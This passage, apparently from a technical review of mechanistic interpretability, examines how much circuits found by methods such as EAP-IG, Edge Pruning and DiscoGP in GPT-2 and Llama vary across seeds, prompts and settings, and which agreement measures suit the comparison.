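Frequencies also don't show which edges appear together. If edges A and B are interchangeable and every run keeps exactly one of them, both may have a frequency of 0.5. Two unrelated edges that each run kept or dropped at random would have the same frequency. The two cases can be distinguished by counting how often both edges appear in the same run. Over 20 runs, the interchangeable edges would never appear together, while the unrelated ones would do so about five times.

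### Agreement before the cutoff

Comparing edge scores avoids the effects of the final cutoff. A rank correlation measures how closely two runs agree on the order of the edges. Kendall's version is the share of edge pairs that the two runs order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Hanna and colleagues consider Kendall correlation flawed for circuits because most edges hardly matter. In GPT-2 small, about 94% of edge pairs consist of two edges outside the top 1,000. Two runs could therefore rank the top 1,000 edges identically and have a Kendall correlation of only about 0.06 if the rest were in random order. In their data, EAP's ranking had a higher Kendall correlation with the ranking from direct interventions than EAP-IG's did, but EAP-IG generally agreed better on the top 50 edges and found more faithful circuits.

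Top-$n$ overlap is the number of edges that appear in both runs' top-$n$ lists, divided by $n$. When the lists partly overlap, this value is higher than their Jaccard index. For example, an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.33. Overlap should be computed at several values of $n$, and edges should be ranked by the same rule the search uses, which for edge attribution patching (EAP) is usually the absolute value of the score.

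Many values in a learned mask may finish at exactly 0 or 1, which leaves those edges tied. The trained parameters behind the mask values break the ties, but the resulting order may mean little among edges that are all firmly on or all firmly off.

### Agreement in outputs

Two circuits can overlap heavily and still produce different outputs. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%.

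Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Two circuits can have the same error but differ from the model on different prompts. If each differs from the model on 10% of prompts, they may differ from each other on 0 to 20%, so researchers have to compare the two circuits' outputs prompt by prompt to measure how far they agree.

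Raw agreement is misleading here because accurate circuits agree often by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 80% of prompts, with unrelated errors, would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

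For these two circuits, 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 84% gives 0.5. Mahale found that IOI circuits from different settings agreed on 60% of prompts but had a kappa of only 0.015. The circuits had about the same accuracy, but the prompts one got right were largely unrelated to the prompts another got right.

Kappa becomes erratic when errors are rare. Suppose two circuits each make two mistakes on 200 prompts. Kappa is about 0 if they share neither mistake, 0.49 if they share one and 1 if they share both. If neither circuit makes any mistakes, kappa is undefined. Harder prompts would help, as would comparing the circuits' logit differences on each prompt.

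The test must also run only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a looser practice, source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit. Under source-level evaluation, two circuits with the same sending components but different edges would run as the same network and agree perfectly. In their experiments, it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

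### Spread in scores

For the spread of a score such as faithfulness over $N$ runs, the usual measure is the standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the score of run $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. It has the same unit as the score, so a standard deviation in KL divergence cannot be compared with one in accuracy. The coefficient of variation, $s/|\bar{x}|$, removes the unit by dividing by the size of the mean.

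The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it can mislead when the mean is close to zero. Suppose faithfulness never exceeds 1 and averages 0.95 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The coefficient is about 0.02. If the researcher instead reports unfaithfulness, the distance from 1, the standard deviation is still 0.02 but the mean is 0.05, so the coefficient is 0.4 and the same runs look about twenty times as variable. KL divergence and circuit error have the same problem because their means get closer to zero as circuits improve.

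The coefficient of variation works even less well for scores that can be negative. Rescaled faithfulness falls below zero when a circuit does worse than the model does on corrupted prompts, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, keeps the negative values because the sign is informative. Three runs with scores of −0.10, 0.00 and 0.13 have a mean of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.115 and a coefficient of variation of 11.5. Adding 1 to every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged but lowers the coefficient to 0.11.

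For single edges, which method looks noisier can depend on the measure of spread. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores generally had a lower standard deviation across prompts than exact effects, but a higher coefficient of variation because their means were also lower. The coefficient of variation is reasonable for comparing scores on different scales, provided the means are well away from zero. For repeated runs of one method on one task, the mean and standard deviation in the original unit are safer.

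### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do two runs usually keep the same edges? | Mean pairwise Jaccard index | Circuit sizes, chance level, spread over pairs |
| Is one circuit a smaller version of the other? | Containment | Both sizes |
| How much of the union appears in every run? | Mutual overlap | Number of runs, both edge counts |
| Which edges are stable? | Selection frequency | Number of runs |
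| Do runs agree on the top edges before the cutoff? | Top-$n$ overlap | Several values of $n$ |
| Do the circuits fail on the same prompts? | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy of each circuit, number of errors |
| How much does the score change between runs? | Standard deviation | Mean, unit, circuit sizes |

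## How much learned masks differ between seeds

Learned-mask searches draw new noise at every training step, so the seed has more chances to affect the result than in other methods. Published results vary on how much this matters. In one experiment, two runs of the same search usually shared at least two thirds of their edges. In another they shared about a third, and in a small image network two masks were almost identical. The experiments differ in what they mask, what they train the mask to do and how they measure agreement.

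### Twelve seeds of Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 seeds for each of three tasks. The first was IOI. In the second, the model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should prefer endings above 43. In the third, it has to choose a pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" after "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". Runs on the same task differed in the random initialization of the masks but had the same target sparsity, which was 97.5% for IOI, 99% for the years and 97% for the pronouns.

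The edges varied from seed to seed, though sparsity and KL divergence hardly changed. Over the 66 pairs of runs, the Jaccard index was generally between 0.5 and 0.7, so each circuit contained 67% to 82% of the other's edges. An IOI circuit at the target sparsity has about 810 edges, so two of them would share roughly 540 to 670, and each would have roughly 140 to 270 that the other lacked. This overlap is far above chance, as random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.013.

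Bhaskar and colleagues describe Edge Pruning as robust to initialization, which is true of its scores. They suggest that the circuits overlap only partially because some components are vital and others redundant. This fits another of their experiments, in which they took one circuit per task and removed its edges one at a time, first from the full model and then from the circuit. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges made no difference to the model and a small difference to the circuit, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The first kind of edge would plausibly appear in every run and the second kind only in some. Testing that would require the same measurement on circuits from several seeds.

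### Twenty runs of DiscoGP

Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times per task on GPT-2 small, changing only the random initialization. The 20 IOI circuits picked the right name on 99.95% of prompts on average, with a minimum of 99.7%. They had between 805 and 1,132 edges, with a mean of 987. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 (0.3%) appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core. They also argue that noise or an unstable search cannot explain the tiny intersection, because every run returned a good circuit. But mutual overlap over 20 runs is a severe measure, and their run-by-run results show how quickly it falls:

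| Runs | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one | Mutual overlap | Expected union of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 18.5% | about 1,900 |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 | 5.9% | about 2,900 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 2.1% | about 4,600 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 0.7% | about 8,600 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% | about 15,000 |

The last column is a calculation for comparison, not a result from the paper. It assumes each run picks 987 of the 32,491 edges at random. Twenty such circuits would cover about 46% of the graph, whereas the DiscoGP circuits covered 20%. Three random circuits would share about one edge, compared with 128 for DiscoGP's first three runs.

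The published totals also set a minimum for the average overlap between two runs. Counting repeats, the 20 circuits contain 19,741 edges. The 20 edges found in every run account for 400 of these, which leaves 19,341 appearances for the other 6,540 edges, or about three each. An edge that appears in $n$ runs is shared by $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of runs. Summed over all edges, this count is at least 22,862, the value reached when the 19,341 appearances are spread as evenly as possible. That is an average of about 120 shared edges for each of the 190 pairs, or a Jaccard index of about 0.065. Random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.015, so the average overlap between runs must be at least four times what chance would produce.

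The true average is probably well above that minimum. The first two runs had an index of 0.185. The third had 967 edges, of which 360 had appeared in at least one of the first two runs and 128 in both. That is 488 shared edges if the 128 are counted once for each run, or an average of 244 per run, for an index of about 0.15. The mean over the three pairs is about 0.16, which means a bit over a quarter of one circuit's edges are in the other.

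Other tasks show a similar pattern. Three of the tasks in the table below come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that test grammar. The model has to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself" (gender), "Ruth wasn't discussing" with "herself" rather than "themselves" (number), and "This woman sees these" with "eyes" rather than "eye" (noun). The pairwise index is for a single pair of runs on each task, and the chance level is calculated from the mean circuit size.

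| Task | Mean edges | Mean accuracy | Edges in all 20 runs | Edges in any run | Index for one pair | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 | 0.185 | 0.015 |
| Gender | 785 | 94.67% | 21 | 4,758 | 0.210 | 0.012 |
| Number | 719 | 96.40% | 26 | 4,531 | 0.211 | 0.011 |
| Noun | 489 | 96.73% | 17 | 3,134 | 0.228 | 0.008 |
| Python documentation | 1,101 | 99.61% | 39 | 6,719 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

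Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these pairwise values are far above chance. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, another small language model. Its 20 IOI circuits had 50 of 11,112 edges in common, but they were more than twice as large as GPT-2's and only 80% accurate, so they are weaker evidence about how many good circuits exist.

The IOI totals also imply that some edges recur in many runs, while many others appear only once or twice. If each run instead kept the same 20 edges and drew the rest from a pool where every edge was equally likely, the pool could have only about 3,700 edges, given that each pair of runs shares about 250 edges beyond the fixed 20. Twenty runs would exhaust that pool, but the actual union is much larger. New edges were becoming rarer by the last run but were still appearing. That run's circuit had 805 edges, of which 82 were new, compared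 with about 645 new edges expected in a random circuit.

The rarely chosen edges may belong to real alternative routes through the model, as Chen and colleagues believe, or they may be harmless leftovers that the sparsity penalty failed to remove. Perfect accuracy doesn't settle this, because a circuit with 200 useless edges can still get every prompt right. The paper says in an appendix that the extra edges "may or may not contribute" to how the circuit works. The experiment therefore shows that DiscoGP finds many different edge sets that all do the task, but not that 6,560 edges take part in IOI or that two circuits with an index of 0.16 use different mechanisms.

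### Matching all of the output or only the answer

DiscoGP and Edge Pruning differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from their results alone why one is less stable. Chen and colleagues isolated one difference, the training loss. They ran Edge Pruning across seeds with its usual loss, the KL divergence from the full model's distribution over next words, and then with DiscoGP's loss, a task-specific cross-entropy.

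| Task | Loss | Mean edges | Accuracy | Lowest pairwise index | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 96.95% | 0.340 | 226 | 787 |
| IOI | Task only | 320 | 98.65% | 0.064 | 35 | 644 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.25% | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 |
| Python documentation | Task only | 1,749 | 99.75% | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 |

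With the task loss, the circuits were smaller and more accurate but differed much more between seeds, probably because the task loss is easier to satisfy. To reach a KL divergence of zero, a circuit has to reproduce the full model's probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A circuit that comes close will also rank the right name higher wherever the full model does so by a clear margin. But a circuit can rank "Mary" above "John" and still get the rest of the distribution badly wrong. The circuits that pass the KL test are therefore roughly a subset of those that pass the task test, and two seeds are less likely to reach the same circuit when more circuits are acceptable.

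Suppose an edge carries the information that the next word is probably a name, and so raises "Mary" and "John" equally. Without it, the circuit might give too much probability to "him" or "the". Minimising KL divergence therefore favours keeping this edge in every run. If the search only measures which name is more likely, the edge is unnecessary, and its survival in one run may be due to noise.

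Masks trained with KL divergence agree more across seeds, but Chen and colleagues suggest that this loss keeps edges that preserve the model's overall output and have little to do with the task. If so, some of the edges that recur across seeds support general language processing, and their stability is weak evidence of how GPT-2 picks the right name. The task loss, by contrast, accepts circuits that give the right answer but otherwise behave quite unlike the model, which accounts for some of the diversity it produces.

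Circuit size could account for part of the effect. On IOI, two 499-edge circuits with an index of 0.340 share about 253 edges. If each lost edges at random until it had 320, they would still share about 104 and have an index of about 0.19. The observed index under the task loss was 0.064, so the smaller size does not fully explain the drop. On Python documentation, the same calculation lowers the index from 0.344 to 0.15, and the observed index was 0.109, so size could explain most of the drop there. The calculation assumes that all circuits under one loss are the same size. They may not have been, and a large difference in size would itself lower the index.

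The table gives the lowest value over all pairs, which depends on the number of runs, because more runs give more chances of a bad pair. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues reported for most of their pairs. Even so, 0.340 is well below their usual range for the same method, model, task and loss. The reason may be that Bhaskar and colleagues aimed to keep about 2.5% of the edges, while Chen and colleagues aimed to keep 1.5%, but no experiment has varied only the sparsity.

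### Masks over individual weights

The highest agreement comes from an earlier study of image networks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) studied whether networks use different groups of weights for different tasks, and they first had to check that their masks were reproducible. They trained 10 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose 10 random pairs of classes for each network. For each pair, they trained two separate masks to find the weights the network needed for those two classes. The mean Jaccard index over the 100 comparisons was 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

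How impressive an index of 0.933 is depends on how many weights the masks kept. Two random masks that each keep 90% of the weights have an expected index of 0.82. Csordás and colleagues used pairs of classes because a smaller task should need fewer weights, which makes the test harder than using nine of the ten classes. But 0.933 would still be a weaker result for masks that keep much of a small network than for masks that keep 3% of GPT-2's edges.

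The search by Csordás and colleagues also had fewer sources of variation than DiscoGP's. DiscoGP uses the same formula for mask noise, but its runs start from different random values. Csordás and colleagues started every weight with a 90% chance of being kept, so both masks began at the same point. They typically sampled four to eight masks per training step and applied them to different parts of the batch, which makes the gradient less noisy. The remaining sources of variation were the mask noise and the data, including its order.

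Csordás and colleagues also warn that agreement may not be high in other networks. If a network contains several redundant sets of weights, searches with different seeds will find different sets, and the index will be below 1 even if the search works as well as possible. They expect redundancy to be more common in networks trained with dropout, unlike the ones they tested, because dropout forces a network to work without any particular unit.

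In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) used the mask formula from Csordás and colleagues but trained the mask for the opposite purpose, to find weights whose removal makes the model forget a few chosen facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant, without harming its other knowledge or general language ability. They searched the upper half of GPT-2's layers. The subnetworks contained about 1.4% of the weights on average, and two random subnetworks of that size would have a Jaccard index of only 0.007.

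Two features of this design would tend to make the result less stable. Each set of facts had only 11 to 40 entries, which leaves many ways to satisfy the loss. There may also be several places to break the same chain of computation, any of which would make the model forget the fact. Bayazit and colleagues note that choosing individual weights may be noisy, because many are redundant and a mask can overfit. These are reasons to expect less agreement than in the image networks, although they are not measurements of it. They are also reasons not to quote 0.933 as evidence that weight masks are stable in general.

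### Seeds when the model is retrained

Senthil Kumar also ran Circuit Condensation with three seeds, but these test a different source of variation. The method removes the edges with the lowest attribution scores, then trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) to make the remaining circuit match the original model's output. It accepts the cut if accuracy and general language ability don't drop too much, and otherwise undoes it and tries a smaller one. The three runs share the original model and data, but each starts with a fresh adapter, so they probably differ in the adapter's starting weights and the order of training examples.

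This procedure does not learn a mask. Each seed also ends with a slightly different network, because the adapter changes how the model computes. Agreement between seeds would therefore mean that training tends to place the behaviour in the same edges. That would be useful to anyone who plans to retrain a model, but it wouldn't show that searching the unmodified GPT-2 gives stable results across seeds.

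The graph is also coarser, with 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small compared with 32,491 in the usual graph, because all twelve heads in a layer share a single input. One edge into an attention layer corresponds to 36 edges in the finer graph (twelve heads with three inputs each). If two runs connect the same early head to different heads in layer 9, they agree in Senthil Kumar's graph but disagree in the one DiscoGP and Edge Pruning use.

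### What could explain the gap

| Experiment | What the search selects | Trained to match | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues | Edges in GPT-2 small | Whole output | 0.5–0.7 for most pairs |
| Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues | Edges in GPT-2 small | Whole output | 0.340 for the lowest IOI pair |
| Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues | Edges in GPT-2 small | Task answer | 0.064 for the lowest IOI pair |
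| DiscoGP, Chen and colleagues | Edges in GPT-2 small | Task answer | about 0.16 over the first three IOI pairs |
| Weight masks, Csordás and colleagues | Weights in small image networks | Task answer | 0.933 on average |

Much of the apparent gap between DiscoGP and Edge Pruning comes from the choice of measure. DiscoGP's mutual overlap of 0.003 differs from Edge Pruning's 0.5 to 0.7 by a factor of about two hundred. On a pairwise basis, the difference is a factor of about three or four.

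Of the remaining explanations, the training target has the best experimental support, since Chen and colleagues changed it within one method and agreement between seeds fell on both tasks. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the image-network masks also had a narrow target (pairs of classes) and agreed almost perfectly.

No such test exists for the other differences between DiscoGP and Edge Pruning. DiscoGP ablates with zeros, which may be why its circuits are larger, and a larger circuit has more room for optional edges. It also has an extra loss term that rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. This term could make runs more alike by pulling in every edge that might act as a backup, or less alike if there are several ways to break the task. To test these differences, a researcher could run DiscoGP with a KL loss, then with interchange ablation, then without the extra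 term, using the same seeds and comparing circuits of equal size. Starting all masks from the same values would show how much of the disagreement comes from random initialization.

Redundancy is the most popular explanation and the hardest to test, because nobody knows how many interchangeable routes GPT-2 contains. Some indirect evidence for it comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers that the Tracr compiler built from known programs, so the correct circuits are known. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly, which suggests that a learned mask can find the correct circuit when there is only one. However, these models have only two or three layers, and the method needed careful tuning on one of them.

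Csordás and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing in networks trained to do two additions. When they masked the early layers and left the later ones intact, performance dropped sharply in a network with 2,000 units per layer but not in one with 800. They speculate that the larger network had combined several pathways to the answer, and that the mask had removed only part of some of them. If spare capacity does produce extra pathways, masks should agree less from seed to seed as networks grow. Researchers could test this directly by training networks of several widths on the same task, repeating the mask search in each, and comparing the results at equal sparsity.

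## How much circuits change with the prompts and the settings

EAP and EAP-IG return the same circuit whenever the prompts are the same, but a new sample of prompts can change it. Each edge's score is an average over the sample, so a new sample shifts every score a little, and an edge that was just above the cutoff drops out of the circuit if its score falls below it.

Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, where "true" means the average over all the prompts the researcher could have drawn. Each edge's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. Over $n$ prompts, the difference between the two sample averages has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The weaker edge therefore ranks higher with probability

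$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 36% with 100 prompts and 13% with 1,000. Getting it down to 5% takes about 2,200 prompts, and halving the gap between the edges would quadruple that number.

If the cutoff falls between these two edges, the search keeps only one of them. Two runs on separate samples keep different edges when exactly one run ranks them in the wrong order, which happens 46% of the time with 100 prompts and 23% with 1,000.

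Edge scores in a real model are not independent, because they come from the same prompts. If two edges tend to score high on the same prompts, much of the variation cancels when the search compares them. With a correlation of 0.9, the search puts the two edges in the wrong order 13% of the time using 100 prompts, the same error rate as with 1,000 prompts and no correlation. Ranking errors also matter only for edges near the cutoff. An edge with a true score of 2 would almost never fall below one with a score of 0.95. Resampling should therefore keep the strongest edges and exchange those near the cutoff, so the overlap between circuits depends on how many edges are near it.

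### How noisy the scores are

Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's effect varied between prompts in GPT-2 small, on IOI and on the task of completing a year. They calculated the exact effect on each prompt by replacing the edge's value and running the model again, which takes two forward passes per edge, or about 65,000 per prompt. The exact effects often had a coefficient of variation near 0.5, meaning that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the coefficient was often above 1.

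The scores of the two edges in the example, with a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 1, therefore resemble EAP scores. If the standard deviation were 0.5, as for the exact effects, the chance of ranking the edges wrongly would be 24% with 100 prompts and about 1% with 1,000. Better estimates would help, but many prompts would still be needed because an edge's true effect varies from prompt to prompt.

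Méloux and colleagues describe EAP's signal-to-noise ratio as often below 1, but that is for a single prompt, and averaging over prompts reduces the noise. With a coefficient of variation of 1, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of its mean. That is precise enough to separate important edges from irrelevant ones, though not to rank edges whose scores are within a few percent of each other.

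### Resampling and rewording the prompts

To see what happens to finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, year completion and subject-verb agreement. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, they changed the prompts in three ways. They created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, generated new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts.

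| Change to the prompts | Mean pairwise Jaccard index | Same, for five matching cases | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

The published averages don't cover the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. The third column averages their detailed results over the five combinations of model and task that have all three figures. The bootstrap average drops to 0.43 there, about half the threshold of 0.8 they tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

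Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives the lowest agreement. For datasets of equal size, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two freshly drawn datasets, since their averages have about the same spread. Something else probably changed between the experiments. On IOI, circuits from the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but 15% with new datasets. Resampling the same prompts would not normally quadruple the error, but a difference in the size or make-up of the original datasets might. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence that sampling noise matters more than a change of wording.

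Méloux and colleagues also found less stability in the larger models. Under the bootstrap, the mean index on IOI was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for the base Llama and 0.34 for the instruction-trained one. They conclude that circuit discovery doesn't scale trivially. But the Llama circuits were also less faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, compared with 11% for the GPT-2 circuits. Circuits that fail this often hardly explain the behaviour, so their instability may only show that the search had not found adequate circuits. A fairer test would compare the models at circuit sizes that give equal faithfulness.

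### Circuits with only a few edges

Some of these circuits are so small that the index is hard to interpret. GPT-2 small had a perfect index of 1.00 for subject-verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge with the standard EAP-IG settings.

The problem is clearest in a comparison of settings on the instruction-trained Llama. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations per task, and the resulting circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, so a single swapped edge can lower the index from 1 to as little as 0.50. They then compared each circuit with the median circuit for its task, which for IOI had six edges. The number of shared edges follows from the sizes and the index:

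| Scoring method | Edges | Index with the median IOI circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 0.286 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating the input | 7 | 0.182 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 12 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Average of the gradients at the two endpoints | 9 | 0.071 | 1 |

Méloux and colleagues call the 0.071 negligible and suggest that the methods isolate different artifacts of noisy scores, but one more shared edge would have doubled it to 0.15. Two of the EAP circuit's three edges are in the median circuit, yet its index is only 0.286. With only three edges, it could not have scored above 0.5. Five of the seven IOI circuits also had the same error, 0.69, despite ranging from 3 to 12 edges. That suggests none of them did much of the task. If so, it hardly matters which edges each one kept.

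Circuit size explains less of the low overlap on the year task. A 10-edge circuit and the 28-edge median circuit shared three edges, for an index of 0.086, while the maximum for those sizes is 0.36. Their errors were almost the same (0.20 and 0.19). The configurations that produced them differed in how they combined scores over prompts (median or sum) and in what they substituted for an ablated value (its value on the corrupted prompt or an average).

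Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, varying the resampling, scoring, ablation and pruning together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of them. About half of these 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 were in at least 30%, and only a handful were in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The settings therefore had a large effect on which edges were included, but only within this small part of the graph.

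In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the corruption. They made corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the word embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the relative spread of the Jaccard index was greatest at a strength of around 0.2. Some change with strength is reasonable, because a small disturbance may reach the output through different edges than a large one.

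### A scoring rule that follows the activation

If part of the variation comes from the approximation, a better approximation should reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, which changes one factor in EAP-IG's formula. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps. Let $a^k$ be one of the numbers an edge carries after step $k$, and $g^k$ the gradient of the task measure with respect to that number. The scores are

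$$\text{EAP-IG:}\;\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\frac{a^K-a^0}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\;\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\bigl(a^{k+1}-a^k\bigr),$$

and each method adds these up over all the numbers the edge carries.

EAP-IG multiplies every gradient by the same average change. But the input can move in equal steps while the activation stays nearly still in one and jumps in the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change that actually took place in that step. Wu and colleagues show the difference with two edges that contribute separately to the output, which in three steps works out as follows:

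| Edge | Change at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge A changes most in the second step, when changing it doesn't affect the output. EAP-IG spreads that change over all three steps, so it ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches. Branches in a trained transformer interact, so the proof doesn't carry over to the whole model. The proof also concerns accuracy, and an accurate score can still vary a great deal between prompts. They argue that CEAP is more stable because EAP-IG is a noisy version of it. This is plausible, because the mismatch between the average change and the actual one would vary between prompts,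 but it would take an experiment to show how much this matters.

They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia on IOI, year completion and subject-verb agreement. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 and ran both methods on each, which gave six pairs of circuits at each circuit size. They analysed each sentence template separately and used 200 steps for both methods.

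Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that CEAP can "substantially lessen" the variation between samples, but in the appendix they more cautiously describe it as clearly better than EAP-IG on the Jaccard index "or at the very least" equal to it. They plot the index for every model, task and template but don't state an average gain, and in some cases there is no gain. The six pairs also come from only four samples, so the spread between them is an unreliable guide to how much the result would change with four new samples.

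CEAP has no consistent advantage in faithfulness. On GPT-2 XL, it needed fewer edges than EAP-IG to reach low unfaithfulness for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and year completion were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations in the test don't follow the path along which both methods score edges. On that path, the whole model responds to the changing input, but the test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values.

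Since the two methods need about the same amount of compute, even a small gain would justify using CEAP. A researcher with enough prompts could instead run EAP-IG on more of them. The experiment used only one sample size, so it doesn't show how many extra prompts would achieve the same improvement. More prompts would make the ranking repeatable, but they wouldn't make the resulting circuit the only one that works. Chen and colleagues showed this with two perfectly accurate IOI circuits that had an index of just 0.041.

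### Different sentences select different circuits

Wu and colleagues separated the templates because they found that each tends to have its own circuit. They took 1,000 agreement prompts with various sentence structures, scored the edges of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, and built one circuit per prompt. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. Noise in the single-prompt scores cannot explain this pattern, because noise would also have lowered the overlap within groups.

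A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared 164, for an index of 0.126. On the teachers' prompt, the full model gave correct verb forms a total probability 0.120 higher than wrong ones. This lead was 0.072 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.224 with the senators' circuit, which means the wrong forms were more probable. The reverse swap did much less harm. On the senators' prompt, the lead was 0.353 for the full model and 0.257 with the teachers' circuit. Wu and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often transfer fails.

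The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. On IOI, the circuits for GPT-2 small had 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, and their average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2. The year task used a single template in which only the noun and the years changed.

Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues, who report 0.80 for paraphrases, compared circuits that each came from a whole dataset. This difference could explain why their results seem to conflict. If two datasets contain a similar mix of sentence structures, their averages can agree closely even though the circuits for individual prompts have quite different edges.

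The mix of templates is then a source of sampling noise. Suppose an edge always scores 2 on one template and 0 on another, and each template makes up half of the prompts. The edge's mean and standard deviation are both 1, as in the ranking example, although its score never varies within a template. A random sample of 100 prompts contains 50 from the first template on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the edge's average score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Drawing exactly 50 prompts from each template would remove that variation and make the result easier to reproduce, with no extra computation. The averaged circuit could still combine two mechanisms that never operate on the same prompt.

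Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to have few non-zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. They compared a dense and a sparse model with similar test loss on two Python tasks, keeping about 5.2% of the edges. On the first task, choosing the matching quotation mark, circuits from different templates had a mean index of 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the second, predicting what follows "else" or "elif", the mean was 0.39 in both models. Sparsity didn't increase the overlap, though even the dense model's overlap was far higher than the near-zero overlap between the two template groups in GPT-2 small.

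Wu and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In the preprint's abstract, they write only that this "may be challenging", which fits the evidence better. They used fifteen sentence structures for agreement, each in a singular and a plural version. That is enough to show that a circuit from one template may fail on another, but not that the number of circuits keeps growing with the number of templates. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates formed just two groups.

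Faithfulness also varies sharply between prompts, partly because of how researchers calculate it. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues measured an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with 31 edges, but it rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. To calculate the score, researchers divide by the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, which is close to zero on some prompts. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the outputs differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that a few prompts with near-zero changes don't dominate the result.

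### The seed compared with other choices

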